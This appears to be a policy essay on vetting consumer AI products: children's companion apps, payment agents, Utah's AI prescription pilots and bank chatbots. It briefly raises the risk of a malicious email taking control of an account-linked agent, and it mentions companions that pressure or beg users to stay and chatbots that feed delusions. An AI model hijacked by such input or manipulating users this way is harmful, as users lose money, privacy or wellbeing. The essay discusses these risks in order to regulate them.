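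Young people in the Gallup survey who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. AI friends may make people lonely, or lonely people may look for AI friends. A single survey can't show which, but following the same people for several years would help. About 93 per cent of respondents had at least one strong friendship in person, so an AI friend is seldom a young person's only one. But the other 7 per cent are more than 1,000 people, and they may be the ones a companion could help or harm most.

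The reasons for letting adults choose don't apply to a nine-year-old, who can't give informed consent. Even a soft paternalist can protect her from a choice she doesn't understand. Parents normally decide for their children, but they can't evaluate an AI companion's behaviour over hundreds of conversations any better than they can test a drug. They also can't read every conversation, and sometimes they shouldn't. A 16-year-old who asks a chatbot about his sexuality has some claim to keep that from his parents.

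Companions for children are therefore a good candidate for premarket approval. The reviewer should ask for evidence from children as well as adults, and should test long conversations, since a chat can drift from giving information to directing action, as the FDA paper notes. Settings that pressure users to stay should be unavailable, not just off by default. Parents would still decide whether their child may use an approved app. Older teenagers could have more say over topics and privacy than younger children.

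The company also has to know which users are children. Blumenthal-Barby and Peoples suggest combining age verification with stricter rules on content. Suppose 1,000 people, 100 of them children, open an app that estimates age from a face. If the software recognises 90 per cent of the children but mistakes 5 per cent of the adults for children, it would send 90 children and 45 adults to the children's version, and ten children to the adult one. The 45 adults, a third of the people in the children's version, might have to show an identity document to get out, and some won't want a companion company to know their names. The ten children in the adult version are a reason to require good responses to suicidal users there too.

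Rules that cover only products sold as companions would miss much of what worries the state attorneys general, because their lawsuits concern ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. If a large share of a chatbot's young users treat it as a friend, reviewers should test it as a companion product.

### An agent with access to accounts

An AI agent that can read someone's email and pay her bills ranks high on the FDA's first axis. The consequences of a mistake depend on which accounts she connects. A reviewer can test whether a malicious email can take control of the agent, but can't know that her rent is due Friday and she has only $300.

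Suppose a user's AI agent gets one payment in 1,000 wrong and makes 300 payments a year. The chance of at least one wrong payment that year is about 26 per cent. With a limit of $50 a payment, a mistake would probably be an inconvenience, but without a limit she could lose her savings. The user should choose the limit, because she knows what she can afford to lose, and reviewers should make sure that the limit works. It will be more reliable if the bank enforces it, since an agent that misunderstands an instruction may also misunderstand its limit.

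Asking her to approve all 300 payments would lead to the same inattentive clicking that makes permission prompts ineffective. She could instead approve the first twenty, then only those above $50, and raise the limit if nothing goes wrong. She can also take back whatever she has delegated. Her friends, whose private messages are also in the mailbox, haven't delegated anything, so a reviewer has to protect them, for example by forbidding the company to train models on her mail.

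### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is using a more formal version of this gradual approach for medical prescriptions. Since 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has been able to issue first prescriptions for acne there. Practising medicine normally requires a licence, but the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax some rules for a limited period, in this case a year. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), adults verify their identity, give informed consent, answer a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and may have a prescription within about 15 minutes.

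The company needs less approval from physicians as the pilot goes on:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review every prescription and must approve it before it reaches the patient.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system has referred to a human.

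Reports differ on the last stage. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes weekly samples, while ABC News quotes the company as promising to sample 10 per cent of each month's prescriptions. To move to the next stage, the company must reach 95 per cent agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and get written approval from the state.

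The state's contract also protects patients from terms they are unlikely to read. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's outputs and from selling patients' data. Similar rules for companion apps would help users more than another consent screen.

The test of agreement is fairly demanding. If the AI really agreed with physicians only 90 per cent of the time, it would have about a 6 per cent chance of reaching 95 out of 100 by luck. The pilot is much worse at finding rare harms. If none of the first 500 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be about one in 170. Sampling can also miss rare errors. If five of a month's 1,000 prescriptions are wrong, a 10 per cent sample has only about a 41 per cent chance of including any of them. This is tolerable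 for acne creams, which seldom do serious harm, but it wouldn't be for blood thinners.

The measured agreement between physicians and AI in Utah's earlier pilot, with a company called Doctronic, depends on how reviewers count it. Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions for 191 drugs. In its first five months, physicians agreed with 91 per cent of its recommendations to renew. When a physician wanted more information, a second one looked at the case, and at least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97 per cent of cases, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports. Only the second figure would meet a 95 per cent threshold, so a regulator should choose the counting method before it sees the results. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed these cases, though the state has begun an independent review.

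Staging can hold a product back. Seven months into the Doctronic pilot, a physician still had to approve every renewal. But it doesn't settle who should have a say. Utah's medical licensing board learned of that pilot only after it had started, and in April 2026 called for its immediate suspension. The state then set up a working group with the board. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the office involved board members before the acne pilot.

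### Services that offer no human

In Utah's pilot, review replaces a physician's approval of each prescription, but patients still choose whether to apply, and they can message a physician through the app or see a dermatologist. The pilot therefore can't show whether good results would justify removing access to a human physician.

Suppose a clinic treats 1,000 acne patients a month and each needs 15 minutes with a doctor, for a total of 250 hours. If the AI handles everyone except 50 patients who insist on a human, doctors spend 12.5 hours on those patients and the clinic still saves 95 per cent of the doctors' time. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, argues that dermatologists should be treating melanoma instead of basic acne. His argument supports offering the AI first, but it is a poor reason to turn the 50 away. If 900 patients insisted, the clinic could fairly make them wait longer,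 as with patients who want only a human to read their scans.

Patients can have good reasons for wanting a human, too. Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can take the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, but Doctronic's system can't. A review that compared only the written decisions of doctors and AI could miss this difference.

Other consumer services already leave people little choice. A bank might use software to scan card payments for fraud, and a chatbot to deal with customers whose accounts the software has frozen. The bank doesn't need to let customers opt out of the fraud software, because no human could check millions of payments as they happen and criminals would opt out. A reviewer should check how often the software freezes honest customers' accounts, and whether it freezes some groups' accounts more often than others'.

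The chatbot is different because a woman with a frozen account and rent to pay needs someone who can look at her case and release the money. Even if the chatbot resolves 99 per cent of disputes correctly, hers may be in the other 1 per cent, and asking the same system again won't help. The bank should have to give her access to a person with the authority to overrule it. Like the form a hospital has patients sign on arrival, a clause she accepted when she opened the account would not be a substitute.

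A bank customer who wants to deal with a person instead of a chatbot could move to another bank, but that helps only if another bank offers human service. If all the banks buy the same chatbot because it is cheap, she loses that choice even though no bank decided to remove it. Reviewers of such a service therefore need to look at what its competitors offer too. The customer can still decide about extras, such as whether the bank's AI may study her spending to offer advice.

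### The case against more vetting

Vetting can take help away from people who have nothing better. If a regulator blocks a mental-health chatbot, a user who can't afford a therapist may search the web or talk to nobody, so the regulator should compare the chatbot with those alternatives, not with good therapy. State officials told Fortune (2026) that the Doctronic pilot could cut costs and prevent lapses in medication, especially in rural areas with few clinicians.

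This argument is strong where the benefit is real, but companies usually know less about benefits than they suggest. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports anecdotes about help in several languages and at any hour, but about three months into the pilot the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Temporary permission can give people access while a company collects that evidence. The FDA's TEMPO pilot similarly exempts some companies from premarket authorisation while they gather data from real use.

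More rules might also entrench large firms, which can more easily afford tests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supports the idea behind the FDA's two axes, but warns that a badly designed framework could delay access and discourage investment. It adds that sharp lines between categories would lead companies to design products around the lines instead of the risks. That is a good reason to increase requirements gradually. But the lack of rules also deters companies. Levy Friedman says many are avoiding anything the FDA might regulate until it explains what it wants, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". A public test would cost small firms less than designing their own and persuading a regulator to accept it, provided the largest firms didn't write it.

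The hardest objection to answer is about taste. Reviewers who fear scandal tend to block too much, so they will probably favour dull companions. People with unusual tastes would lose most, including adults who want a rude, morbid or erotic companion and understand what it is. Limiting reviewers to judging defects helps, but people will disagree about what counts as a defect, as with the companion that begs its user to stay. In doubtful cases, reviewers should set a cautious default that adults can change. They should ban only features that hardly anyone would want if they understood them.

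### The case for more vetting

Some harms are visible only when someone looks at many users at once. Suppose a chatbot with 100 million users feeds delusions in one user out of 10,000. Almost everyone's experience is fine, reviews are good and no family knows of another case, yet 10,000 people are getting worse. They can't protect themselves by choosing more carefully, because delusions affect the judgement they would need. The company has the conversations and could look for a pattern.

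The company has a reason to look for such a pattern voluntarily, since it wants to avoid scandals and lawsuits, but it also has a reason not to look too hard, because finding one creates evidence for the people suing it. A legal duty to search for serious harms and report them would remove that excuse, and independent reviewers could check the results on samples of conversations with names removed. Some users will still reasonably object to strangers reading what they told a companion, so reviewers could run most of the checks with software inside the company's own systems and ask for consent before a person reads a conversation in full.

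Another objection is that vetting may make people careless. Utah's agreement with Nolla states that it is not an endorsement or approval by the state, and forbids the company to imply otherwise in its advertising. Yet a Becker's Hospital Review headline about the pilot began "Utah approves", and many patients will think the state has done so. If vetting halved the harm from each hour with a companion app but the reassurance doubled the hours people spent on it, total harm would stay the same. A regulator can reduce this effect by stating exactly what it tested, such as "responds safely to users in crisis", instead of calling the app approved. It should also track how much people use the app after the review, because tests of the app alone would not show changes in their behaviour.
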